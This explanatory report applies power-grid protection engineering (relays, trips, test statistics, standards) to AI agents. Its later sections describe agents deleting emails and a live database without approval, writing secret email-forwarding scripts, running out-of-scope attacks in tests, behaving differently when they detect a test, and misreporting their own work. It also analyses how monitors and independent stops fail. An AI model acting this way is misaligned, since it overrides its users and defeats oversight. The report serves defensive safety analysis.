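A success rate of 99.9 per cent for a learned relay is not directly comparable with the 5.6 per cent misoperation rate of existing relays in 2024, because the misoperation rate leaves out cases in which a relay correctly did nothing. A learned relay would have to get those cases right as well.

PSRC estimates that a 99.9 per cent success rate would cause dozens of errors a day across a major grid. If a grid had 5,000 relays and each met ten disturbances a day, such as switching, sudden changes in load and faults on other lines, the relays would make 50,000 decisions a day. If one in 1,000 were wrong, they would make 50 mistakes a day, or about 18,000 a year. By comparison, NERC recorded 1,085 misoperations across North America in 2024.

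The result depends heavily on how many disturbances each relay must classify, and a developer could reduce that number by using a conventional element to screen out the obvious cases. A test score still means little unless the proportion of harmless events in the test is roughly the same as in service.

### Two applications already in use

Neither of the two working applications in PSRC's report lets a model alone decide whether to trip. The first helps a recloser determine when to restore a line. After a fault on one phase, some relays open only that phase and leave the other two in service. The electric fields of the two live conductors can keep a weak secondary arc burning on the disconnected one. If the breaker recloses before this arc goes out, the fault returns and the relay has to trip again.

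A relay manufacturer added a small neural network that detects the secondary arc from the shape of the voltage on the open phase. Most of the training examples came from simulations, but many were real recordings from customers. The network's output is one of several weighted criteria, including others based on harmonics and the voltage angle, so a mistake by the network does not necessarily decide the outcome.

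In one example, detecting when the arc went out could have shortened the wait before reclosing the breaker from 1.2 seconds to 0.5. In three published recordings, the neural network identified an arc that went out after about 300 milliseconds, one that never went out and one that restarted, though its output was less steady in the last case. Three recordings are too few to establish an error rate.

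The second application proposes settings for distance relays. It is a search program, and it works in steps:

1. It maps the lines around the relay and selects faults to simulate, including cases with one component out of service.
2. It calculates a set of ordinary settings as a starting point.
3. It simulates the faults and scores each set of settings, with separate values for trips that are late, too fast, unwanted or missing.
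4. It varies the settings, keeps the better ones and repeats the simulation.

The values in the score determine whether the program favours dependability or security, so a person still has to make that choice. A utility has used the program on a 115-kilovolt line. It produces ordinary numerical settings that a colleague can check against a coordination study and a technician can test, so engineers have a chance to find any program error before the settings reach a relay. The settings can still be wrong if the grid model used in the simulations is inaccurate.

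### What the standards allow

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety equipment, barely covers learned models. Its 2010 edition mentions AI as a way of correcting faults and recommends against this use at SIL 2 and above, but that entry doesn't directly address a model that makes the trip decision. The standard also calls for developers to trace each requirement through the design to the code, and a neural network has no lines of code that correspond to individual requirements. IEC (2025) put a draft of the third edition to a vote.

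A separate technical report, TR 5469, deals with the subject directly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) distinguishes three uses:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a model that decides when to close a valve.
- A conventional safety function that protects equipment controlled by AI.
- AI as a tool for designing a safety function, such as a program that proposes settings.

The report describes risks and available methods for each use but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to add them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German notice for the first part, says companies should use the requirements together with the existing safety standards. The second part gives guidance, according to *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, will contain examples, and comments on its draft closed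 on 11 April 2026.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water, or in managing road traffic. High-risk systems must meet requirements for transparency and human oversight. People must be able to monitor these systems and intervene, which is different from approving each action. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties and that those for critical infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027.

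### What the security agencies advise

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives voluntary advice on using AI in the computers that run physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, led the work with its Australian counterpart.

The agencies are most definite about large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots. They say these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they may be unreliable and can produce plausible but false information. Developers also usually build some randomness into language models, so the same readings could lead to different responses.

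CISA's advice on smaller predictive models is milder. It notes that some modern controllers already run them, for example to detect anomalies or keep equipment in a known safe state. It advises owners to limit how far AI may control equipment without a person in the loop, and to set thresholds at which control returns to a conventional system.

The fastest protection systems act too quickly for a person to approve a trip, so the advice for them favours keeping the conventional relay and using AI for slower work, such as recommending how to relieve an overheating line.

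CISA also warns of drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as a plant changes, and recommends updating models with new data. In a safety system, updating them would conflict with the practice of keeping approved logic fixed, unless the company treated each retrained version as a modification and approved it again. Tools that explain a model's decisions might make such reviews easier, but the agencies say it is unclear whether those tools are good enough for industrial equipment.

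### Combining a model with conventional protection

A designer who wants to use a model alongside a relay has to decide what happens when they disagree. Suppose the relay misses 2 per cent of faults and trips needlessly in 0.1 per cent of harmless disturbances, while the model misses 5 per cent and trips needlessly in 0.5 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, the combinations perform as follows:

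| Arrangement | Faults missed | Needless trips in harmless disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Relay alone | 2% | 0.1% |
| Either can trip | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Both must agree | 6.9% | 0.0005% |

If either the relay or the model can trip the line, the model adds dependability without affecting the relay's own trips, but there are six times as many needless trips. If a trip requires both, needless trips almost disappear, but the model can block a trip that the relay would have made correctly. Neither arrangement would achieve these figures if one faulty current transformer gave both devices wrong readings.

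The other approach is to let a model run the equipment and leave the trip to a conventional system. On the reaction vessel, a learned controller might adjust the feed while the separate pressure trip stayed as it was. The trip's required reliability then depends on how often the controller lets the pressure reach the limit. If that happened ten times as often, the trip would need to be ten times as reliable.

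Designers often don't know how frequently a learned system's protection will have to intervene. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys similar arrangements in robots and vehicles, where a verified safety layer can override a learned planner. It finds that researchers rarely measure how often the planner proposes something unsafe, or what happens if both layers are uncertain.

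A designer can also limit the actions available to the model. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes hypothetical software that manages a vehicle fleet's electric power systems. When a system overheats, the software may read temperatures and run a simulation. If the predicted risk is too high, a separate supervisor may authorize a reversible power reduction with a fixed maximum. If any check fails, the software does nothing to the vehicle and alerts a person.

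This is an illustration and includes no results from service. It also depends on the machine having a safe way to wait. A vehicle can often run at lower power until someone looks at it, but a relay that waited for a person would leave the fault on the line.

### AI agents in grid operation

Grid operators mainly describe AI as a source of advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as a way to give control-room staff faster information and recommendations. Researchers are now building agents, which are systems, usually built around a language model, that plan a series of steps and use other software to carry them out.

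In the power-system agents that Al-Refai and colleagues review, conventional software commonly does the calculations. If an engineer asks what would happen after the loss of a line, the language model selects the study to run, and an established program calculates the flows and voltages. This prevents the language model from inventing the numbers, but it may still choose the wrong study or misreport the result.

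Some agents go further and propose corrections. One of them, Grid-Agent, looks for ways to relieve overloads and correct out-of-range voltages. It tries each change in an isolated simulation, has a second agent check the result, and undoes changes that fail. Undoing a change on a real grid can be much harder, because a generator that has tripped may take hours to return to service.

Another system, GAIA, only advises human dispatchers. In rare events, when dispatchers would most need the help, its recommendations could be correct but late, or not urgent enough. In Spain in 2025, dispatchers had 32 seconds between the Granada trip and the complete blackout.

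Al-Refai and colleagues conclude that the evidence shows such agents are feasible but does not yet show that they are robust enough to deploy. Most tests used standard grid models, selected tasks or past records. The tests did not fully cover cascading failures, corrupted measurements, outdated grid maps or the loss of a tool the agent depends on. Developers usually checked whether the final answer was feasible but did not prove that every step the agent could take to reach it was safe.

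Many of the agents' records list the tools an agent used, but few identify who approved an action or was responsible for it. An agent may explain its reasoning in plain language, but most studies did not test whether the explanation was accurate or helped operators make better decisions.

Security is among the least developed areas. An overcurrent relay trips on a measured current, whereas an agent may also read documents, messages and database entries, any of which could contain an attacker's instructions. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend giving agents access only to the tools they need and keeping permission to advise separate from permission to operate equipment.

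## Applying the procedure to a general-purpose AI agent

A general-purpose agent can take on almost any task a person could do at a computer, such as answering customers or rewriting software. Grid operators mostly want advice from AI, but some companies already let general-purpose agents change working systems. How much of that authority people could approve in advance depends on which part of a protection system the agent resembles.

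### Two roles for the agent

An agent can be authorized to act, as a relay is. It can also be the process that a separate device stops, as a pressure trip stops the reaction in a vessel. The precedents fit the second role more closely.

In a plant or a grid, the device authorized to act is usually much simpler than the process it protects. The designer of a pressure trip has to know how fast the pressure can rise and how much the vessel can withstand, but can leave much of the chemistry unexplained. A general-purpose agent is useful, powerful and hard to predict, so it resembles the chemical process more than the pressure trip.

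The device that stops an agent must not depend on the agent, just as a plant's trip must not depend on the ordinary controls. An instruction held in the agent's working memory does not meet this condition. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the instruction appears to have been lost when the agent condensed her large inbox to fit its memory. The agent began deleting emails, and Yue could not stop it from her phone.

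A limit outside the agent can work even when an instruction fails. NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents, reported in November 2026 that two agents had made 31 attempts in five days to open applications on its employees' accounts. One agent's owner had told it four times not to act on its own. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that none of the attempts reached employee data.

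The comparison with a plant is limited because an agent trying to finish a task may change the permissions or records on which the stop depends, whereas a chemical reaction doesn't alter its own relief valve. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* distinguishes what an agent is allowed to do from what it is capable of doing, and the designer of a stop has to plan for its capabilities. The stop also needs something to measure. It can count deleted files or money spent, but it can't easily measure whether a change was what the user wanted.

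Like the pressure trip behind a learned controller, the stop must be more reliable if the agent often reaches its limits. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks a year and the stop fails 1 time in 100. If the agent tries to exceed its authority in one task a year, one attempt will get through every hundred years on average. If it tries in 192 tasks, nearly two will get through each year. The figure of 192 is based on a study by Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of test runs, according to SmarterArticles. Ordinary work may produce far fewer attempts.

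### A narrow authority, step by step

Suppose an agent runs a company's online shop. It installs new versions of the software and watches for faults. The company wants to let it restore the previous version without asking when the error rate exceeds a set limit.

The case meets the four conditions for automation. The company can tolerate 10 minutes of failed orders, but at night an engineer needs 15 minutes to log in and understand the fault. The shop can count its errors, and the previous version worked the day before. Returning to that version needlessly would only leave the shop without the new features for a few hours.

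The company bases the setting on normal traffic, in which the shop handles 1,000 requests a minute and about 2 of them fail. If the rule triggered at more than 4 errors in a minute, chance alone would set it off in about one minute out of 19. If it triggered at more than 50, chance would almost never set it off, but the rule would miss a fault that affected 3 per cent of customers. The company chooses 50 because it can tolerate smaller faults until an engineer looks at them.

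The previous version is not always a safe state. If the new version changes how the shop stores its data, the old one may not be able to read the latest orders. The company therefore arms the rule only for versions that leave data storage unchanged. It also limits the rule to the first hour after installation, because a later rise in errors probably has another cause.

| Element | What the company approves |
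|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 50 errors in each of two successive minutes, while the rule is armed |
| Action | Restore the previous version of the shop's software |
| Limit | Once per new version, one version back, and no change to any other system |
| Independent check | A separate program confirms the conditions and makes the change |
| Test | Simulated faults and harmless disturbances on a copy of the shop, then one real return in a quiet hour |
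| Review | An engineer examines every return, and every failure to return, the next working day |

The agent does not have permission to change the shop's version directly. It sends a request to a small conventional program, which counts the errors using its own data source and rejects the request if any condition is not met. The agent can't alter this program or its settings. If the errors exceed the limit and no request arrives within a minute, the program calls an engineer.

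The program checks five conditions: high errors in the first minute, high errors in the second minute, less than an hour since installation, unchanged storage, and no earlier return to the old version. A tester can try all 32 possible combinations and check that the program restores the old version in only one of them.

Someone outside the team that runs the agent should approve the rule, as a reliability coordinator approves a remedial action scheme. The reviewer would ask what happens if the shop needlessly returns to the old version on its busiest day, or if the return stops halfway. Engineers can bypass the rule for a stated time during planned work.

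After each return, the reviewing engineer checks whether the errors actually exceeded the limit, whether the return fixed them and whether it caused other harm. If the errors came from a failure at the payment processor, the rule worked as designed but the return was unnecessary. The company could then add a sixth condition and repeat the approval and tests.

### "Repair the fault as you judge best"

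Suppose the company keeps the trigger but tells the agent to repair the fault as it judges best. The agent might restart a server, rewrite part of the program, change customers' records or buy more computing capacity. The company can still set when the repair may start, record every command and keep a separate means of stopping the agent, but several other steps of the procedure no longer work.

Nobody can establish in advance that a general-purpose agent's action is safe, because the action has not yet been chosen. In April 2026, a coding agent encountered a fault while working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small software company. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent set out to fix the fault on its own initiative and deleted the storage that held the company's live database.

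A finished repair is also hard to define. If the company requires only fewer than 2 errors a minute, a shop that turned away every customer would meet that requirement. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mismatch between agents and ordinary software testing. Testers can compare a conventional component with an exact specification, but instructions such as "escalate appropriately" are incomplete and depend on the situation.

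The approval study fails for a related reason. The reviewer of a remedial action scheme can simulate a needless operation because the scheme has a known action. If a repair consists of five steps and the agent can choose any of 20 commands at each, the number of possible repairs is:

20⁵ = 3,200,000

This leaves out whatever the agent might write inside each command. A reviewer can't simulate every possibility and has no dependable way to pick out the worst. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to how AI models are made. A conventional safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for its use, starts from a precise design, but developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it.

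When the agent restores the previous version, a reviewer can check that action against the rule that called for it. With a repair the agent devised itself, the reviewer can judge only the result, and a reckless method that happened to work may look like a success. The agent's own account may also be wrong. OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because of the model's poor reporting of its own actions. The reviewer therefore needs records that the agent can't edit.

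Retraining an agent to correct one mistake may change behaviour that was acceptable before, as with a learned relay. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the company as suspecting that training meant to make models resist malicious instructions caused the behaviour. OpenAI said it was uncertain.

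### How many tests would be enough

If a system fails with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs so many clean tests that a system with p = 0.001 would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

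The tester therefore needs 2,995 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the total to about 4,740.

| Failure probability to rule out | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

The number of tests alone need not be an obstacle. If simulating one fault in the shop takes 20 minutes, 50 copies of the shop running in parallel could complete 2,995 tests in about 20 hours.

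The company has to know how often an agent fails to cure a fault and how often its repair does something worse. For the first, 29 clean tests would support the claim that the agent reduces risk tenfold, which is the most that process engineers usually credit to a person. The second is the reason to demand thousands of tests, though this may seem unfair when people repair faults as they judge best without them. The company might tolerate the loss of all its customer records far less often than once in 1,000 repairs, and 29 tests are too few to show that such a loss is that rare.

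The arithmetic holds only if the tested system stays the same. OpenAI published the safety report for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, shelved GPT-6.1 by the end of that month, and released GPT-6.2 about two weeks before the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of it in early December, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The count of clean tests restarts at zero with each new version, unless someone can show that the old results still apply. A company that rents a model can stay with the version it tested only while the provider keeps offering it, and Lee and colleagues warn that providers may update a model without notice.

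Researchers have paid little attention to how long a test result stays valid. Mirto and colleagues classified 262 papers on checking agents and related systems by main concern, and counted 105 on behaviour and 14 on validity over time.

The tests must also represent real use. Yue's agent had worked properly for weeks on a test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. Even a good sample can easily miss rare situations. One that arises in 1 fault out of 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in 3,000 tests. If the agent responded to that situation by deleting the customer records, it could still meet a target of 1 failure in 1,000. An average failure rate is a good indication of the risk from a valve, because a valve that fails to close can do only limited damage, but there is no such limit for an agent with no list of permitted actions.

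A relay responds the same way to a test current and a real one, but a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose a model exceeds its authority in 2 per cent of runs when it detects no sign of a test, and never when it does. If it detects 95 per cent of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.1 per cent, one-twentieth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

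OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a 9 September revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also told readers to consider the card's results alongside the signs that the model had recognized that it was being tested.

### What testers measured in 2026

AISI, a government body that tests AI models, examined GPT-6 Astra in simulations before its release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an unauthorized attack on simulated software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did this occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope.

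These figures are closer to a measure of how often the model would call on a safeguard than to a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a safeguard fails when called on, because AISI had switched off the safeguards designed to block such attacks. They don't give the demand rate in ordinary use, because AISI designed the scenarios to look for this behaviour. AISI named the model's possible awareness of the simulation as the main limitation.

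OpenAI's own simulation ranked the two models in the opposite order, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulation | GPT-6 Astra | Out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of runs |
| AISI's simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | Out-of-scope attack in 6.3% of runs |
| AISI's simulation, smaller set of tests | GPT-5.5 | None |
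| OpenAI's simulation | GPT-6 Astra | 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks |
| OpenAI's simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 serious flags |

Astra's 34 flags amount to about 1 in 1,600 tasks. OpenAI's simulation covered a wider range of misconduct in different tasks, so both results may be right. Buyers who saw only one result would choose different models depending on which one they saw.

The zero for GPT-5.5 is weak evidence, because Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that it came from a smaller set of tests. If there had been 30 runs, for instance, a model with Sol's rate of 6.3 per cent would have had a 14 per cent chance of passing them all.

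OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra resembles the approval step for a protection scheme, in that a test result kept a system out of service. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, whereas a remedial action scheme has to satisfy a reviewer that doesn't own it.

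Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes a trade-off much like the one between dependability and security. The new model was less likely than earlier ones to stop before finishing a task, but more likely to continue without permission. Jain said balancing the two remained difficult. Relay engineers can sometimes avoid this trade-off by adding a second measurement, and a separate permission check could do the same for an agent. Developers could then make the agent as persistent as they liked without giving it more authority.

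The successor's published tests measure what it can do when asked, not whether it stays within scope. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to manage this, so the result does show that a barrier can fail much sooner than its designers expect.

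### Copies of one model

A company might have a second copy of the model check each repair the first proposes. Suppose each copy would approve 1 in 100 harmful repairs. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve 1 in 10,000. But the two copies have the same training, so they are likely to misjudge the same cases, just as identical sensors can fail from the same cause.

The common-cause formula for sensors gives a rough idea of the effect. With p = 0.01 and a shared fraction β, the chance that both copies approve a harmful repair is:

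βp + ((1 − β)p)²

| Shared fraction of mistakes | Harmful repairs that both copies approve |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 15% | 1 in 640 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

The 15 per cent figure is an estimate from field records of process transmitters, and copies of a model may not do as well. Random variation in a model's answers may sometimes make two copies disagree, but it doesn't supply knowledge that both lack.

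Shared causes also affect how testers should count incidents. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took unauthorized actions on the live internet directed at real people and organizations. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which counts 19 instances in 122 attempts and reports no known harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that 17 of the 19 actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, and that researchers tied all 19 to "a few connected behaviors". Treating them as 19 independent failures would give too much weight to a few causes. A developer who corrected one of those causes might prevent many incidents.

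Copies that run separate services can also act at the same time, as the data centres did. If a payment company failed and 1,000 shops used the same agent with the same rule, every copy might return its shop to the previous version within minutes. Each shop would then review its own case and find that the rule had worked.

### Proposals that borrow from safety engineering

Researchers have begun to adapt parts of the engineers' procedure to AI agents. For the measuring part, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics covering how consistently an agent behaves, how well it copes with disturbances, how well its stated confidence predicts success, and how much harm its failures do.

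One metric measures how consistent an agent is across repeated attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, its consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all of five attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because the user knows what to expect in both cases. An agent that succeeds in four of five scores only 0.36.

Across 15 models released over about two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could still alter the result, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke the rules of their tasks less often, but on one of the two benchmarks, models had hardly improved at telling their likely failures from their likely successes. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on the agent to call a person when it is unsure.

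The main runs covered 165 tasks on one benchmark and 26 on the other, with five attempts at each, for totals of 825 and 130 runs. That is enough to compare models but far short of 2,995, and five attempts at one task are not equivalent to attempts at five different tasks. Rabanser and colleagues exclude rule-breaking from their overall score because a good average can hide rare catastrophic failures.

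A second proposal, the runtime assurance contract in *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026), is a set of mandatory checks that a consequential action has to pass while the agent is working. One check might establish that the agent's information is up to date, and another that a qualified person can review the action in time. A check that fails or has an unknown result blocks the action. If no reviewer is available, the action waits or stops. The agent can't approve its own action or change its own limits.

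Zabolotnii compares mandatory checks with adding risk signals into a single score. In an example from a software vendor's documentation, the signals have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the system blocks an action when the total reaches 0.6. An action that sets off only the strongest signal scores 0.45 and goes ahead. Of 87 unsafe file changes constructed for the comparison, the score let 80 through. The mandatory checks let 7 through at first, and none after Zabolotnii revised them.

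Lowering the score's threshold below the smallest weight let any one signal block an action, and the score then gave the same results as the checks. The advantage therefore came from letting each signal block an action by itself, as in one-out-of-two voting, rather than from the contract as such.

In a later, harder test, a model from another developer wrote 79 new unsafe changes without seeing the checks, and the contract let 35 of them through. Zabolotnii attributes 19 of the 35 to faults in the test or to problems that the checks were never meant to find. The other 16 were about a quarter of the 62 changes that the checks should have caught. Both decision rules missed the same cases, because no way of combining signals can make up for a missing detector. The result also shows the value of a tester who does not share the designer's assumptions.

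In a final trial with 72 simulated requests to merge software changes, the contract and a conventional program with the same information both made every decision correctly, according to two AI judges. Zabolotnii warns that the judges came from the same model family and could make the same errors. Because the requests were simulated, the trial doesn't show how the contract would perform in a working company.

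### Does a narrow authority need a general AI?

In the shop, the small separate program that makes the return to the old version safe contains no AI, and it could restore that version without a request from the agent. A critic can therefore argue that any authority narrow enough for its safety to be assured can be exercised without general AI.

System safety engineers have raised related doubts. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf argues that nobody can properly assess the risk of a general-purpose model without first defining where and how people will use it. She proposes borrowing from automated driving the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system may operate. For the shop's agent, such a description would restore much of the list that "as you judge best" removed.

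Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies Leveson's work on accidents to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argues that safety is a property of the whole system of people, organizations and technology, so developers can't secure it by improving the model alone. For example, the harm from an agent's mistaken deletion depends partly on whether the company keeps backups where the agent can't delete them. Qinghua Lu, a member of the United Nations scientific panel on AI, likewise told Hindustan Times that assurance has to cover "both the AI itself and the system around it".

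Supporters of agents can accept these points and still argue that general AI is useful. Within fixed limits, the shop's agent could read the error records, look for the cause, write a correction and test it on a copy of the shop without changing the real one. It could then request one of six approved actions, such as restarting a server or switching off a new feature. If each action is safe whenever the separate program allows it, a wrong choice wastes time but does little harm. A reviewer would also have to check the actions in combination, but six actions make only 36 ordered pairs.

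Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, built something similar for a working business application. Each action has a typed contract that states what information it needs, who may request it, what the software must check first and whether a person must confirm it. A contract for refunds, for example, might require an order number and an amount no greater than the customer paid. The model proposes the refund, and the application carries it out.

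In 25 trials, the model completed 23 tasks under these contracts and took no unsafe action. With safety layers switched off, it completed only 17. The contracts seem to have helped because specific error messages led the model to correct its request, whereas general ones led it to repeat the request or falsely report success. The designers ran the trials on their own system, and by the earlier arithmetic, 25 trials without an unsafe action rule out only an unsafe rate above about 11 per cent.

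The trials also exposed a mistake that permissions can't prevent. Without the contracts, the model twice changed the wrong record. The application's own checks allowed both changes because the user was entitled to make such changes and the requests were in the correct form. Sohail and Haider found that only having the user choose between similar records, or confirm the change, could catch this mistake. But if a person confirms each change, the action is no longer pre-authorized.

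The supporters' case is strongest where limits keep the harm tolerable whatever the agent does. If an agent may refund up to £50 at a time and 20 times a day, it can lose the company at most £1,000 a day, even if every refund is wrong. The company can know this without estimating how often the model errs, but if it runs 100 copies of the agent, it needs a limit on their combined refunds. The harm from deleting the only copy of a record or sending a confidential file to a stranger has no such ceiling. The critics are right about actions like these, and the company has to withhold permission or have a person approve each one.
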